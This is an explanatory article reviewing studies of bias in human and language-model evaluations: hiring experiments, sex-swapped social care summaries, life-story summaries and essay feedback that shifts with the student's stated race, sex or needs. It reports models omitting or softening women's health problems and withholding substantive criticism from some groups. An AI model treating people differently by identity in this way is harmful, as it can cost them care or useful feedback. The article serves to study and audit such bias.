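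Tierney and colleagues tested several explanations, and their data best supported the idea that participants have learned to recognise such studies. People who had taken part in a similar experiment before were more likely to favour women, perhaps because they guessed this one's purpose and did not want to look sexist. People who strongly rejected sexist beliefs also favoured women, so some of them may have sincerely wanted to correct for discrimination. But that motive explains less well why only men showed the preference, because men are on average less supportive of feminism and more afraid of appearing sexist.

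One result did fit the original theory. Male evaluators became less favourable to women after the researchers gave them a blow to their self-image, though even then they did not prefer the men. The researchers suggested that wanting to appear fair and wanting to protect one's ego may conflict, but they called this highly speculative.

The original finding may have been a fluke, or attitudes may have changed in the 15 years between the two experiments. If participants were hiding their preferences, the new result is also weak evidence about employers who don't know that anyone is watching. Whatever the explanation, the police-chief experiment is no longer good evidence that people shift their criteria to favour men. The replication did not retest the experiments on admissions, juries or the schoolgirl, so it doesn't affect their results.

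Researchers also usually have each participant in such studies make only one choice, so the results can show that a group is biased but not which of its members are. Axt and colleagues found that 47 of 68 studies of bias between social groups published in four leading journals in 2015 relied on a single judgement per person. Single judgements are unreliable, which makes real effects easy to miss and chance findings more common.

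### Committing to criteria in advance

If people adjust their criteria to fit a candidate, an obvious remedy is to make them choose the criteria first. Uhlmann and Cohen tried this in another of their 2005 experiments. Asking people to commit to specific criteria before a mock hiring task eliminated the discrimination, according to *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment* (Roy, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024).

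The invented example shows why this could work. Suppose that, before they know who has the degree, 55% of evaluators decide it matters more, and they stick to that. Mark will get 55 votes in version A and 45 in version B, as he would if names made no difference. The evaluators can still prefer one strength to the other but can no longer switch preferences to suit him.

The idea quickly reached people who hire. Albiston (2012), in *Empirically-Based Search Practices*, included the police-chief experiment in a presentation to a University of California roundtable. But there is still little evidence that the remedy works in hiring. Tierney and colleagues did not repeat the commitment experiment, and their main result makes it harder to repeat, because a remedy can't remove a bias that participants don't show.

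The best support comes from a study of a different kind of judgement. Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, had people evaluate scientific studies that compared day care with care at home. Some had to say which of two research methods they considered more valid before they knew what either study had found. People who had not committed to a method rejected the one whose results contradicted their beliefs. Among those who had committed, prior beliefs did not predict how they rated the evidence.

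Tierney and colleagues reanalysed these data and also found that people's beliefs mattered more than their wishes. Parents who used day care but believed that home care was better judged the evidence according to that belief, even though they presumably hoped that belief was wrong. So people may shift their standards without wanting any particular outcome. An evaluator who merely expects men to make better police chiefs could do the same and still sincerely claim to have no preference.

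Even when the criteria are fixed in advance, people can apply them differently to different candidates. Axt and colleagues designed a task in which participants admit or reject applicants to an honour society. They are told to give equal weight to two grades, an interview score and a recommendation letter. The better applicants total 14 points out of 16 and the weaker ones 13, a difference that is hard to see at a glance, and each application includes a photograph. Across nine studies with more than 9,000 people, participants were more lenient towards attractive applicants and towards members of their own group. Some of these participants wanted to be fair and believed that they had been.

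Roy and colleagues later used this task to compare 30 ways of reducing the bias towards attractive applicants, with more than 20,000 participants. Only four worked. Most of those four gave people a concrete strategy for attending to the relevant criteria and ignoring the rest, which is similar in spirit to committing in advance. But some very similar interventions had different effects, so one that resembles a successful intervention may still fail. Regardless of these results, written criteria also give an auditor something to compare the stated reasons with.

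### Crossed designs with language models

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, ran a crossed experiment using 10,800 invented profiles of freelance software developers in France. The profiles covered all combinations of skills, experience, price, reputation and other attributes, with three kinds of name: European male, European female and Arabic male. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and inexpensive Google model, scored each profile out of ten for 16 projects. The researchers ran every prompt three times, and the score varied for only 2.48% of the profile-project pairs, so there was little noise.

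On average, the names changed the scores by 0.002 points or less, but the model weighed some credentials differently depending on the name. Too little experience typically lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, and men with Arabic names lost about 0.07 points less than men with European names. Having no track record on the platform typically lowered the score by 1.2 points, and men with Arabic names lost about 0.07 points more. These differences largely cancelled out in the average.

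They are also tiny, at about a twentieth of the standard deviation of the scores. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that weak credentials hurt minority candidates more, but their results are mixed. For Arabic names, the model penalized a weak reputation more and missing skills and experience less. Names mattered more when the model ranked candidates side by side than when it scored them one at a time. Many of the experiments on people also involved a direct choice between candidates, so scores for single candidates may understate the problem.

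The researchers had the model explain each score briefly, but they analysed the scores and quoted only a few of the explanations, so we can't tell whether the model cites experience more often when a man has it. To find out, a researcher could give a model both versions of Mark and Claire's files many times, alternate which candidate comes first, and count how often it cites the degree in each version. An unfamiliar job and unfamiliar strengths would be better for this test, because models have probably read about the police-chief experiment in training and might favour the woman for the same reason that experienced human participants seem to have.

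## Summaries of social care records with the person's sex swapped

English councils allocate social care according to need, so an older person whose summary understates their health problems could get less help. A flattering description, which would help in a reference letter, can therefore do harm here. Rickman (2025, *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*) tested whether language models summarise the same care record differently for a man and a woman.

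### Two versions of each record

The records came from a London local authority and dated from 2010 to 2020. Rickman used the part of the care assessment in which a social worker briefly describes the person's needs. There were records for 3,046 older people, but most of these descriptions were unsuitable. Many were shorter than 200 words, and those longer than 500 words needed more memory than the computer had. Rickman also removed duplicates and any that would not describe a comparable situation if the person's sex were swapped in the text, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence.

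Llama 3, an open model that Meta released in 2024, corrected the spelling and punctuation of each portrait and then rewrote it for the other sex. "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", and "an older lady" became "an older gentleman". Rickman dropped any pair whose versions differed in the number or length of their sentences, not counting words such as "man" and "woman". This left 617 people, 361 of them women, with an average age of 82.5.

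Four models then summarised both versions of each portrait. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were recent at the time, while Google's T5 and Meta's BART dated from 2019. Each model used six length settings, from a maximum of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) to no limit. Multiplying 617 people by two sexes, four models and six settings gives 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. The university's press release, LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly gives the number of pairs as 29,616.

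### Scoring sentiment

Sentiment scoring uses a small language model to rate how positive or negative each sentence is. The scoring model may be biased, so Rickman first tested three of them on the original portraits, where the male and female versions had the same content. One model scored the male versions about 0.007 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Rickman's working paper of the same title (2025). The gap was far too consistent to be chance, so Rickman discarded that model and kept the other two, Regard and SiEBERT, which showed no significant difference. One of the study's main results is a gap of the same size, so without this check the model's bias could have been mistaken for a finding.

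Rickman compared the summaries with a regression that, slightly simplified, looks like this:

sentiment = baseline + model + sex + (model × sex) + length limit + record + error

The "record" term accounts for whatever makes one record's summaries more negative than another's, so the regression compares the male and female summaries of each record as a matched pair. The "model × sex" term allows the gap between male and female summaries to differ between models.

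Gemma's summaries were more negative about men on both tools. SiEBERT labels each sentence positive or negative, and the share of positive sentences was 4.2 percentage points higher for women. On Regard, which scores from 0 to 1, women's summaries scored 0.0069 higher. Llama 3 showed no significant gap on either tool. T5 was slightly more negative about women on both, while the two tools gave conflicting results for BART. The results for T5 and BART were not significant in some of Rickman's alternative regressions, but those for Gemma were significant in all of them.

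It is hard to tell from sentiment alone who is better off. "He is underweight" is negative, but a care manager needs to know it. The two sentiment tools also barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.09, and they disagreed about whether longer summaries were more positive or more negative. The scores show that Gemma treated the two versions differently, but seeing how requires looking at the words.

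### Counting themes and words

Rickman used Llama 3 and Gemma to find terms in the original portraits that belonged to four themes, removed the irrelevant terms by hand, and counted how often the rest appeared in the summaries. The originals used every term equally often for both sexes, so any difference between the sexes in the summaries had to come from the summarising.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
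|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used 4.7% more physical-health terms about men than about women, 8.1% more mental-health terms and 9.9% more terms about appearance. All three gaps were significant after a false discovery correction. Rickman also writes that Gemma used more subjective language about men, but the counts for men and women are practically identical. Llama 3 had no significant gaps, and the counts were large enough that gaps the size of Gemma's would have shown up. BART used more subjective language about men, and no other theme differed significantly for BART or T5.

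The differences between Gemma's summaries for men and women are small in any one summary. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each sex, and the men's had one extra physical-health term for every five or six summaries.

These counts are also rough. The software matched the beginnings of words, so "pain" would also match "painting". The list of physical-health terms includes "care needs", so a vague reference to a woman's care needs counts as a mention of her physical health. Gemma often wrote about women this way, so the gap in mentions of specific conditions may be larger than 4.7%.

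Another flaw is that Rickman's test on themes treated every occurrence of a term as independent, although the six summaries of one version of a record probably repeat many of the same terms. This could make the gaps look more certain than they are. BART's sentiment scores were almost identical at the three longest limits, which suggests that it mostly wrote the same summary each time. However, the same test found no gaps for Llama 3, and a test prone to false positives should have found some there too. Rickman also repeated the study on about 400 invented case notes, and Gemma again mentioned physical and mental health significantly more for men.

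For single words, Rickman was stricter. A word counted as different only if the totals differed after a false discovery correction and a second regression agreed:

log(expected count) = baseline + sex + length limit + record

This again compares two versions of the same record. Because it uses logarithms, the coefficients convert into ratios. The coefficient for "unable" was 0.30, which means that Gemma used the word about 1.35 times as often for men (e^0.30 ≈ 1.35). By this standard, 34 words differed between the sexes for Gemma, 21 for BART, two for T5 and none for Llama 3. Here are some of Gemma's:

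| Word | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| describe | 3,295 | 1,764 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| able | 689 | 848 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

The biggest differences come from how Gemma opened its summaries. It tended to begin a woman's with a phrase like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", and a man's with "Mr Smith has care needs". The longer opening doesn't play down anything by itself, but it uses up words, and a summary limited to 50 tokens has few to spare. If that were why summaries left out women's health problems, the gap between women and men should shrink as the limit rises. Rickman found no sign of this in the sentiment scores, but did not report the same check for health terms.

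Rickman concluded that Gemma was more direct about men's disabilities, and Gemma's use of "unable", "require" and "complex" supports this. The 18 uses of "disabled", which looks like the strongest example, could come from as few as three records, because each version of a record had six summaries. Gemma also used "able" more often for men, which doesn't fit the pattern.

To check whether Gemma had produced the gap by inventing illnesses for men, Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and compared them with the original records. The four models together had invented a condition 18 times out of about 1.6 million opportunities, and 11 of those were for women. So almost all the extra diagnoses in the men's summaries came from the records, and the women's summaries had omitted them.

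### A fact left out and a fact softened

Rickman distinguishes inclusion bias (which facts a text mentions) from linguistic bias (how it words them). These correspond to evidence selection and framing. One pair of Gemma summaries, about an 84-year-old who lives alone, has both.

The man in this pair has "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The woman's version reads: "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." Her version omits the fact that she has no care package. Poor mobility becomes "limitations", a word so mild that a reader would not know she has trouble moving around. Only her version describes the person as able to manage their own personal care. A care manager who had time to visit only one of them would probably choose him.

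The pair illustrates the distinction but is weak evidence of bias. Rickman published only excerpts, so the care package may be mentioned elsewhere in the woman's summary. Rickman also did not measure the noise floor, so the difference within any one pair could be due to chance. The evidence that sex made a difference comes from the totals.

Other pairs are harder to classify. In one pair, the man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the summary of the same record for a woman mentioned "subsequent health complications". The second phrase is softer wording for the same events, but a researcher checking it against a list of diagnoses would record three omissions. Researchers therefore have to decide how specific a mention must be to count.

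BART ended its summary of the female version of one record with the claim that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but left this out of its summary of the male version. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rickman argued that even one such sentence could affect what a care professional does.

### From Gemma to the tools councils use

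Over half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, according to LSE, but it is unclear which models they use. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) notes that the tools on offer include Minute, built by a government team, and Magic Notes, from the company Beam. Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, an official record published in December 2025, shows that the council's summaries come from an OpenAI model. That model works from recorded conversations, whereas Rickman's models worked from a social worker's written description of the person.

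Newcastle's staff must check each summary for errors and omissions before they add it to the case file. A social worker who was in the conversation may well notice that a summary doesn't mention the missing care package. But she sees only one version, so she can't tell that the model would have described a man's mobility more bluntly.

Google said its teams would examine the findings and pointed out that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma, which was by then in its third, according to Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*. The objection is reasonable, and today's models are far more capable than either generation. But newer models are not necessarily less biased, since Gemma showed more differences than the two models from 2019. Llama 3 and Gemma came out in the same year and are similar in size, but only Gemma showed a gap, so each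 model has to be tested separately. Rickman published the code and the invented case notes, so this is fairly easy to do.

The result may also depend on the kind of text. Rickman took the idea of inclusion bias from Steen and Markert, whose *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) compared summaries of news articles after changing the sex of the people in them. All the models they tested, including BART, showed little inclusion bias. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests for language models, includes a version of this news test with 683 pairs of articles. But a model that passes it could still fail on care records, because a one-sentence news summary has little room to mention anyone's health.

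The records in Rickman's study came from one authority and concerned older people. They were also short, while real care records can span decades and force a model to leave out much more. No care manager read the summaries, so the study can't show whether women would have received less care.

### Life stories that cannot be swapped

Changing the person's sex is easy in a care record that is mostly about falls and medication, but much harder in a life story, where race and sex may have shaped the events. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) used 154 life stories from interviews in which Black and White Americans described their lives as chapters of a book. Three small open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B) summarised each story five times and listed the person's core values.

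A difference between the summaries of Black men and White women could simply reflect different lives. So the researchers compared each summary with its own interview, and then checked whether the model had changed some groups' stories more than others'. They measured shared wording, similarity of meaning, and the emotional and social content of the text. For the last of these, they used a relative change:

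change = 2 × (summary − interview) ÷ (|summary| + |interview|)

Suppose words about family make up 1% of one woman's interview and 3% of her summary. The change is 2 × (3 − 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 1. If another woman's interview has 2% and her summary also has 3%, the change is 0.4. The model altered the first woman's account more, but it wrote about family equally often in both summaries. A model that summarises everybody in the same stock way could appear to favour a group because that group's interviews differed more from the stock version.

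On this measure, words about family and social life increased more for White interviewees than for Black ones. Summaries of White men showed the largest relative gains in competence, while warmth rose for Black men with all three models. The summaries shared a similar amount of wording with the interviews across groups. How closely they matched the interviews in meaning varied more, and where groups differed, White men's summaries were often the closest.

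In the second comparison, Subbiah and colleagues avoided the problem of different interviews by running the same interview again with one added sentence that stated the person's race and sex. They measured how often each core value appeared with and without the sentence. If "hard work" came up for 40 of 100 women without it and for 30 with it, the shift would be minus 10 percentage points. Apart from random variation, any shift must come from the added sentence. But the model may already have inferred the person's identity from the story, and this comparison misses any bias that was present without the sentence.

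With the sentence added, Llama 3.1 8B listed hard work more often for White men and less often for White women. All three models became less likely to credit Black men with self-awareness or personal growth, which makes this result more convincing than the first. The researchers tested many themes, groups and models without reporting a correction for the number of tests, so some isolated findings are probably due to chance. They also acknowledged that many shifts were small.

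Three psychology researchers then read eight of the interviews in full and rated the summaries. In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries, they rated the White interviewees as more competent than the Black ones, at 3.67 against 2.79 on a four-point scale. With only four people in each group, differences between the individuals could explain this gap. The raters found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black interviewees, and gender stereotypes more often in summaries of men than of women. One Black interviewee had described growing up with few positive experiences of White people, which a summary described as a "hatred for white people".

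The raters also answered questions about omissions, but the researchers discarded those answers because the raters had mistakenly thought that the summaries covered the whole interview rather than one part of it. The raters still described serious gaps in their written comments. Summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death, and another woman's account of childhood sexual abuse did not appear at all. The researchers did not report whether such omissions were more common for any group.

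## Feedback on identical student essays

People rarely see the letters and case notes that others write about them, but a student reads the comments on her essay and uses them to revise it. If nobody tells her that her argument needs evidence, she may never add any. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested whether language models comment differently on the same essay when the prompt describes its author differently.

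### One added sentence

The study used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14. Half the essays discussed whether a school should require community service, and half argued that a face-shaped hill on Mars is a natural landform. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3, all old models by now, commented on every essay. The basic prompt told the model to act as an English teacher and write comments that would "best address the student's needs".

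The researchers then repeated the request twelve times, each time adding a different sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student has a learning disability designation." Including the basic prompt, there were 13 versions of each request and 31,200 sets of comments in all. The table shows some of the words that became more or less common.

| Student described as | Compared with | More common | Less common |
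|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | great, powerful, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| Hispanic | White | English, vocabulary, cultural, family | evidence, claim, reasoning, error |
| Asian | White | culture, respect, academic, education | evidence, claim, vague, confusing |
| Female | Male | love, empathy, wonderful, consider | claim, data, detail, try |
| English learner | No description | verb, tense, spelling, apostrophe | evidence, argument, reasoning |
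| Learning-disabled | No description | let's, easier, shorter, simpler | analysis, argument, reasoning |
| Low-achieving | High-achieving | spelling, error, unclear, should | compelling, nuanced, depth, potential |
| Unmotivated | Motivated | let's, great, love, interesting | clarity, structure, nuanced, academic |

Comments for "White" students focused more on argument and evidence. "Black" students got more praise and more encouragement to write about their own lives, but less feedback on evidence and grammar. Comments for "Hispanic" students resembled those for English learners, although the prompt contained no information about their English.

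Some of the differences are in framing. When correcting "i" to "I", GPT-4o wrote to one "Hispanic" student that the capital letter would keep the writing formal and correct, and to one "Asian" student that it would "show self-respect". GPT-3.5 wrote to a "female" student that community service could benefit "girls like us".

### How to find the words that differ

*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) used US Senate speeches about abortion to show that the obvious ways of comparing word use pick out the wrong words. Subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's put "the" and "to" among the top words, because the rates of very common words vary most. Ratios favoured rare words instead. The odds of a Republican saying "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for forms of "baby".

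Their solution is a weighted log-odds score. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, used it to find stereotypes in models' descriptions of imaginary people, and Tan's team adapted their version. For each word, the score is:

score = log[(a + p) ÷ (A + P − a − p)] − log[(b + p) ÷ (B + P − b − p)]

Here a is the number of times the word appears in one group's comments, and A is the total number of words in those comments. b and B are the same counts for the other group. Without p and P, each bracket would be the word's odds, which are its count divided by the count of all other words. Subtracting the logs compares the two odds, so a score of zero means both groups saw the word at the same rate.

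The terms p and P define the prior, which works like adding P imaginary words to each group, p of which are the word being scored. Tan and her co-authors based it on both groups' comments combined, so it moves the two odds closer together. It also prevents a word that one group never saw from getting an infinite score. With a larger P, it takes more evidence to show a difference between the groups.

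The last step is to divide the score by an estimate of how much it would vary by chance:

z = score ÷ √[1 ÷ (a + p) + 1 ÷ (b + p)]

In an invented example, "evidence" appears 400 times in 100,000 words of comments for Black students and 500 times in 100,000 words for White students. The word makes up 0.45% of the combined text, so a prior of 10,000 words includes it 45 times. Adding the prior to each group's counts gives odds of 445 ÷ 109,555 = 0.00406 for Black students and 545 ÷ 109,455 = 0.00498 for White students. The score is the difference between the natural logs of these odds, about −0.20. Dividing it by the square root of 1/445 + 1/545, which is 0.064, gives a z of about −3.2. A word that appeared 4 times against 5 would have the same score, but its z would be only −0.3.

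Tan and colleagues kept words that had a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 and appeared at least 30 times. They then focused on words that met both criteria for more than one model, which makes chance findings less likely, and listed the 20 with the highest scores for each description.

### Withheld criticism and added praise

Tan's team concluded that the models showed two biases that psychologists had already found in people. Positive feedback bias is giving too much praise, and feedback withholding bias is leaving out criticism that the student could have used.

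Croft (2011), in *The Feedback Withholding Bias*, designed an experiment to distinguish withholding criticism from adding praise. Undergraduates who believed they were advising school students marked essays with two highlighters, blue for passages that needed work and yellow for good ones. Croft measured the highlighting in centimetres. In the second of two studies, participants used less blue when they thought the author was Black, but about the same amount of yellow, so they had withheld criticism without adding praise.

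Word frequencies can't distinguish withheld criticism from extra praise. Suppose a model makes the same five criticisms of an essay whoever wrote it, but adds three sentences of praise for one student. Critical words will make up a smaller share of the feedback she receives, even though she has received every criticism. To show that the models withheld criticism, Tan and her co-authors would have had to count the critical comments, because their word lists are also consistent with extra praise.

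The models' comments resemble human feedback in tone. According to *The conflicted language of interracial feedback*, people who commented on a poorly written essay used simpler vocabulary, more personal pronouns and more positive emotion words when they thought the writer was Black. Tan told The Hechinger Report, an education news site, that the models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit".

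But the models don't match human evaluators exactly. In earlier experiments that Croft describes, White evaluators praised the content of a Black student's essay more but corrected its mechanics just as much, whereas the models also used fewer grammar words for Black students. Croft found that withholding was strongest among people who wanted to avoid looking prejudiced but had little personal commitment to avoiding prejudice. That may explain the human pattern, but not how a model came to produce a similar one.

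### A word list scored on its own source

Tan's team measured the size of the shifts by "concentration", the percentage of words in a set of comments that are among the 20 words most typical of one description. They ignored function words and words about the essay topic. The next table adds their estimated changes to the average for the basic prompt.

| Word list | Basic prompt | Matching description | Opposite description |
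|---|---|---|---|
| Low-achieving | 10.6% | 13.0% | 6.4% (high-achieving) |
| English learner | 4.9% | 8.7% | none |
| Learning-disabled | 3.3% | 6.6% | none |
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% (White) |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% | 2.8% (White) |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% | 5.7% (male) |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% | 6.8% (motivated) |

Describing a student as Black nearly tripled the frequency of words from the "Black" list, adding about two words in every hundred. The gap between girls and boys was only about one word in a hundred. Describing a student as White also made words from the "Black" list slightly more common, so mentioning any race seems to prompt some talk about identity.

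These gaps are probably overstated, because the researchers built each list from the same comments they then scored. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this circular analysis. If someone sent a model the same prompt twice and got two batches of comments, each using 1,000 different words about 100 times apiece, some words would be more common in the first batch by chance. The 20 words with the largest excess in the first batch would appear about 117 times each there and 83 times each in the second. The first batch would therefore score about 40% higher on a list of those 20 words, even though the prompts were identical.

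Chance is unlikely to explain a near tripling, especially for words that showed a gap in several models' feedback. But significance tests on these gaps mean little, because the researchers chose the words because their use differed. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) recommends splitting the texts at random, developing the measure on one part and testing it on the other. Tan's word lists were fairly stable after 300 essays, so her team could have built them from half the sample and tested them on the other half.

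One of their checks comes close to this. They generated new comments with only a name in the prompt, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily, and scored them with the existing lists. Black names increased the share of words from the "Black" list, and names that weren't White or male slightly increased the shares from the "learning-disabled" and "unmotivated" lists. But these effects were smaller, less consistent and noisier than those of stated identities. They could be smaller because new comments remove some of the circularity, because a name is a weaker signal than a stated race, or both.

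The words in the feedback also varied with the essay topic. When Tan and her co-authors made separate lists for community service and Mars, the top words for race and sex overlapped by only 24–38%, compared with 63–72% for learning needs and motivation. They counted only exact matches, and many of the words that didn't match were near-synonyms. The same stereotype may also be expressed in different words in feedback on an essay about volunteering and one about Mars. But noise would also reduce the overlap, so no single word on the identity lists deserves much weight.

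### Comparing whole texts instead of words

In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) used a method that doesn't require a word list. They chose 600 student essays that contained gendered words and had six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Llama 3 8B, comment on them.

In their first experiment, they changed male words to female ones in 300 essays, so that "cowboys" became "cowgirls", and did the reverse in the other 300. In the second, they left the essays unchanged and described the author in the prompt as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed one. The type of school therefore changed along with the student's sex.

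They then converted each set of comments into an embedding, a list of numbers (3,072 in this case) that represents a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If we think of each list as an arrow, the difference between two texts is:

cosine distance = 1 − cos(angle between the arrows)

Arrows that point the same way have a distance of 0, and arrows at right angles have a distance of 1. For example, if each arrow had two numbers instead of 3,072, the arrows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) would have a cosine of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2.

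A permutation test then estimated how large the average distance would be by chance. Du's team mixed the two sets of comments, split them at random and recalculated the average 5,000 times. Changing male words to female ones raised the distance above the chance level by 0.008 to 0.011, depending on the model. The reverse change had no clear effect. Stating the author's sex made a difference with GPT-5 mini (0.007), GPT-4o mini (0.016) and Llama 3 8B (0.030), but not with Gemini or the two DeepSeek models.

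The researchers also measured the noise floor by resubmitting 300 of the essays unchanged. They described the results as mostly non-significant, though three of the six p-values were below 0.05. This discrepancy matters little because the largest departure from chance was 0.0003, far below the main effects.

For GPT-5 mini, repeated comments on the same essay had an average distance of 0.1610, and shuffled comments had an average distance of 0.1612. This is a bigger puzzle, because shuffling pairs comments on different essays, which should be much further apart. Either the comments were so generic that they would suit almost any essay, or the calculation did not match them by essay in the way the paper describes. The other distances are hard to interpret until somebody settles this.

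Du and colleagues also infer a lot from the difference between the two directions of swapping. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn that finding one significant result and one non-significant result does not show that the two differ, and that researchers should test the difference directly. The gap here is probably wide enough to pass such a test. But the two directions used different essays, so the subject matter could explain the gap.

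### What a distance leaves out

An embedding distance can detect changes that nobody thought to list, but it is a single number and doesn't show what changed. It could be the same whether girls got harsher, kinder or more useful comments. Some of the distance may be appropriate, since comments on an essay about cowgirls should mention cowgirls. The swapped words also mostly describe people in the essay rather than its writer. A boy can write about his mother, so changing "mother" to "father" doesn't test how a model treats boys.

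Du and her co-authors had to read the comments to find out what had changed. They concluded that girls got warmer and more personal feedback but also more orders, such as "Avoid overly complex sentences", while boys got more suggestions. The evidence that girls got more orders is weak. On their measure of language that leaves the student a choice, GPT-4o mini's comments scored 28.0 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, so Alex, whose sex was unstated, got the least choice. They also drew their examples from the comments that differed most, which exaggerates the contrast, much as Tan's word lists do.

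Tan's team found nearly the opposite, with "consider" and "may" more common for girls and "try" more common for boys. But both studies found a warmer and more personal tone towards girls.

### When feedback should depend on the student

A teacher might object that good feedback should differ between students. Tan's prompt asked for comments that met the student's needs, so a model that ignored the description of the student would arguably have followed the prompt poorly. Tan and colleagues accept that adapting feedback to students can be better than treating them all alike, but they want developers to make clear how their tools adapt it.

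The objection is strongest for attributes that are relevant to teaching. An English learner may need an explanation of a rule when a native speaker needs only a reminder. But the essays were identical, so the label added no errors to correct, and there is no obvious reason to give an English learner less feedback on evidence and reasoning. The label "learning disability" is less informative, because a disability could affect reading, writing or maths, and not every student who has one needs shorter sentences. A teacher would need to know more about the student before simplifying the feedback.

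A teacher can't tell what an essay needs from the student's race or sex. The Hechinger Report notes that many educators argue that acknowledging students' identities and experiences makes them more engaged. But a model told only that a student is Black has no information about her experiences, so it has to guess from what it associates with Black people. If she has written about her family, it can respond to that without being told her race. Assuming that a Hispanic student needs help with English is worse, because a teacher who wanted that help for a student could tell the model that he was learning the language.

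Tailoring can't justify different scores for the same work either. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a study by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing different scores depending on the student's race, social class and school background. Teachers are unlikely to type a student's race into a prompt, but learning platforms often hold such records and could pass them to a model.

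The best argument for considering race comes from research on how students react to criticism. Cohen, Steele and Ross found that Black students who received only criticism were less motivated than White students and more likely to see the evaluator as biased. When the evaluator also invoked high standards and assured students that they could meet them, Black students responded as positively as White students, and both groups identified more with the skills involved. A model could use this approach with every student without withholding criticism or knowing anyone's race.

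## Résumé summaries split into facts and judgement

Nghiem and colleagues had language models write résumé summaries that separated facts from judgement. Each summary had exactly four sentences. The first three could report only what was in the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how the applicant's experience fitted the job. Changing the applicant's name should change the first three sentences if the name affects which facts a model reports, and the fourth if it affects the model's judgement.

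### One résumé under eight names

The researchers built 1,073 artificial résumés around realistic career histories. They gave each past job four tasks, copied word for word from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. One task was analytical, one managerial, one operational or technical, and one social. The résumés listed duties but no achievements or failings, so the models had no weaknesses to mention or leave out.

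Most résumés came in five variants with different tasks, for a total of 5,118. Each résumé appeared with three real job postings and under eight names typical of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. The models were GPT-4o-mini and three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 32B, all small and dated by now. Each model summarized every combination twice, which produced 5,118 × 3 × 8 × 4 × 2 = 982,656 summaries.

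The researchers prompted the models to write "the applicant" and "they". No summary contained a surname or a gendered pronoun, and 99.6% left out the first name. The researchers then dropped any set of eight that was incomplete or had the wrong number of sentences, leaving 928,568 summaries.

### Shuffling the names

Eight summaries of one résumé for one posting, differing only in the name, form a matched group. To find out whether some names get longer summaries on average, the researchers calculated:

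T = variance of (L₁, L₂, …, L₈)

Here L₁ is the average length of the summaries for the first set of names, such as those of White men, and L₂ to L₈ are the averages for the other sets. The more these averages differ, the larger T is. To estimate how large T would be by chance, the researchers used a permutation test. They shuffled the eight names within every matched group and recalculated T, repeating this 1,000 times. If names make no difference, the real T should look like the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a T at least as large as the real one.

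Suppose a model summarises each of ten résumés twice, once under the name Mark and once under the name Claire, and Claire's summary is always two words longer. Swapping or keeping the names in each pair gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements. Only two of them give an average gap of two words: the one where Claire's summary is always longer and the one where Mark's is. The p-value is therefore 2 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.002. Because names are swapped only within a matched group, a résumé that produces long summaries does so for both names and can't create a gap.

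All four models showed a significant difference in summary length, but the largest was only 0.71 words in a summary of about 100 words. The same test, applied to how positive the summaries were, found no average difference above 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

### Comparing name swaps with reruns

The permutation test compares averages, so it finds directional differences but misses instability. If a woman's name lengthens half the summaries and shortens the other half by the same amount, T will be zero. To detect such changes, the researchers compared individual summaries, starting with their wording:

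similarity = words that appear in both texts ÷ words that appear in either

For example, "led a team" and "led a department" have two words in common out of four, so their similarity is 0.5. The researchers calculated the average similarity between summaries with different names, and then between two runs with the same name:

gap = similarity across names − similarity across reruns

A negative gap means changing the name altered the wording more than running the prompt again did. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap was between −0.004 and −0.010, depending on the sentence. For the open models, it was −0.02 to −0.03 in the first sentence and −0.05 to −0.07 in the third and fourth.

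### What the factual sentences can tell us

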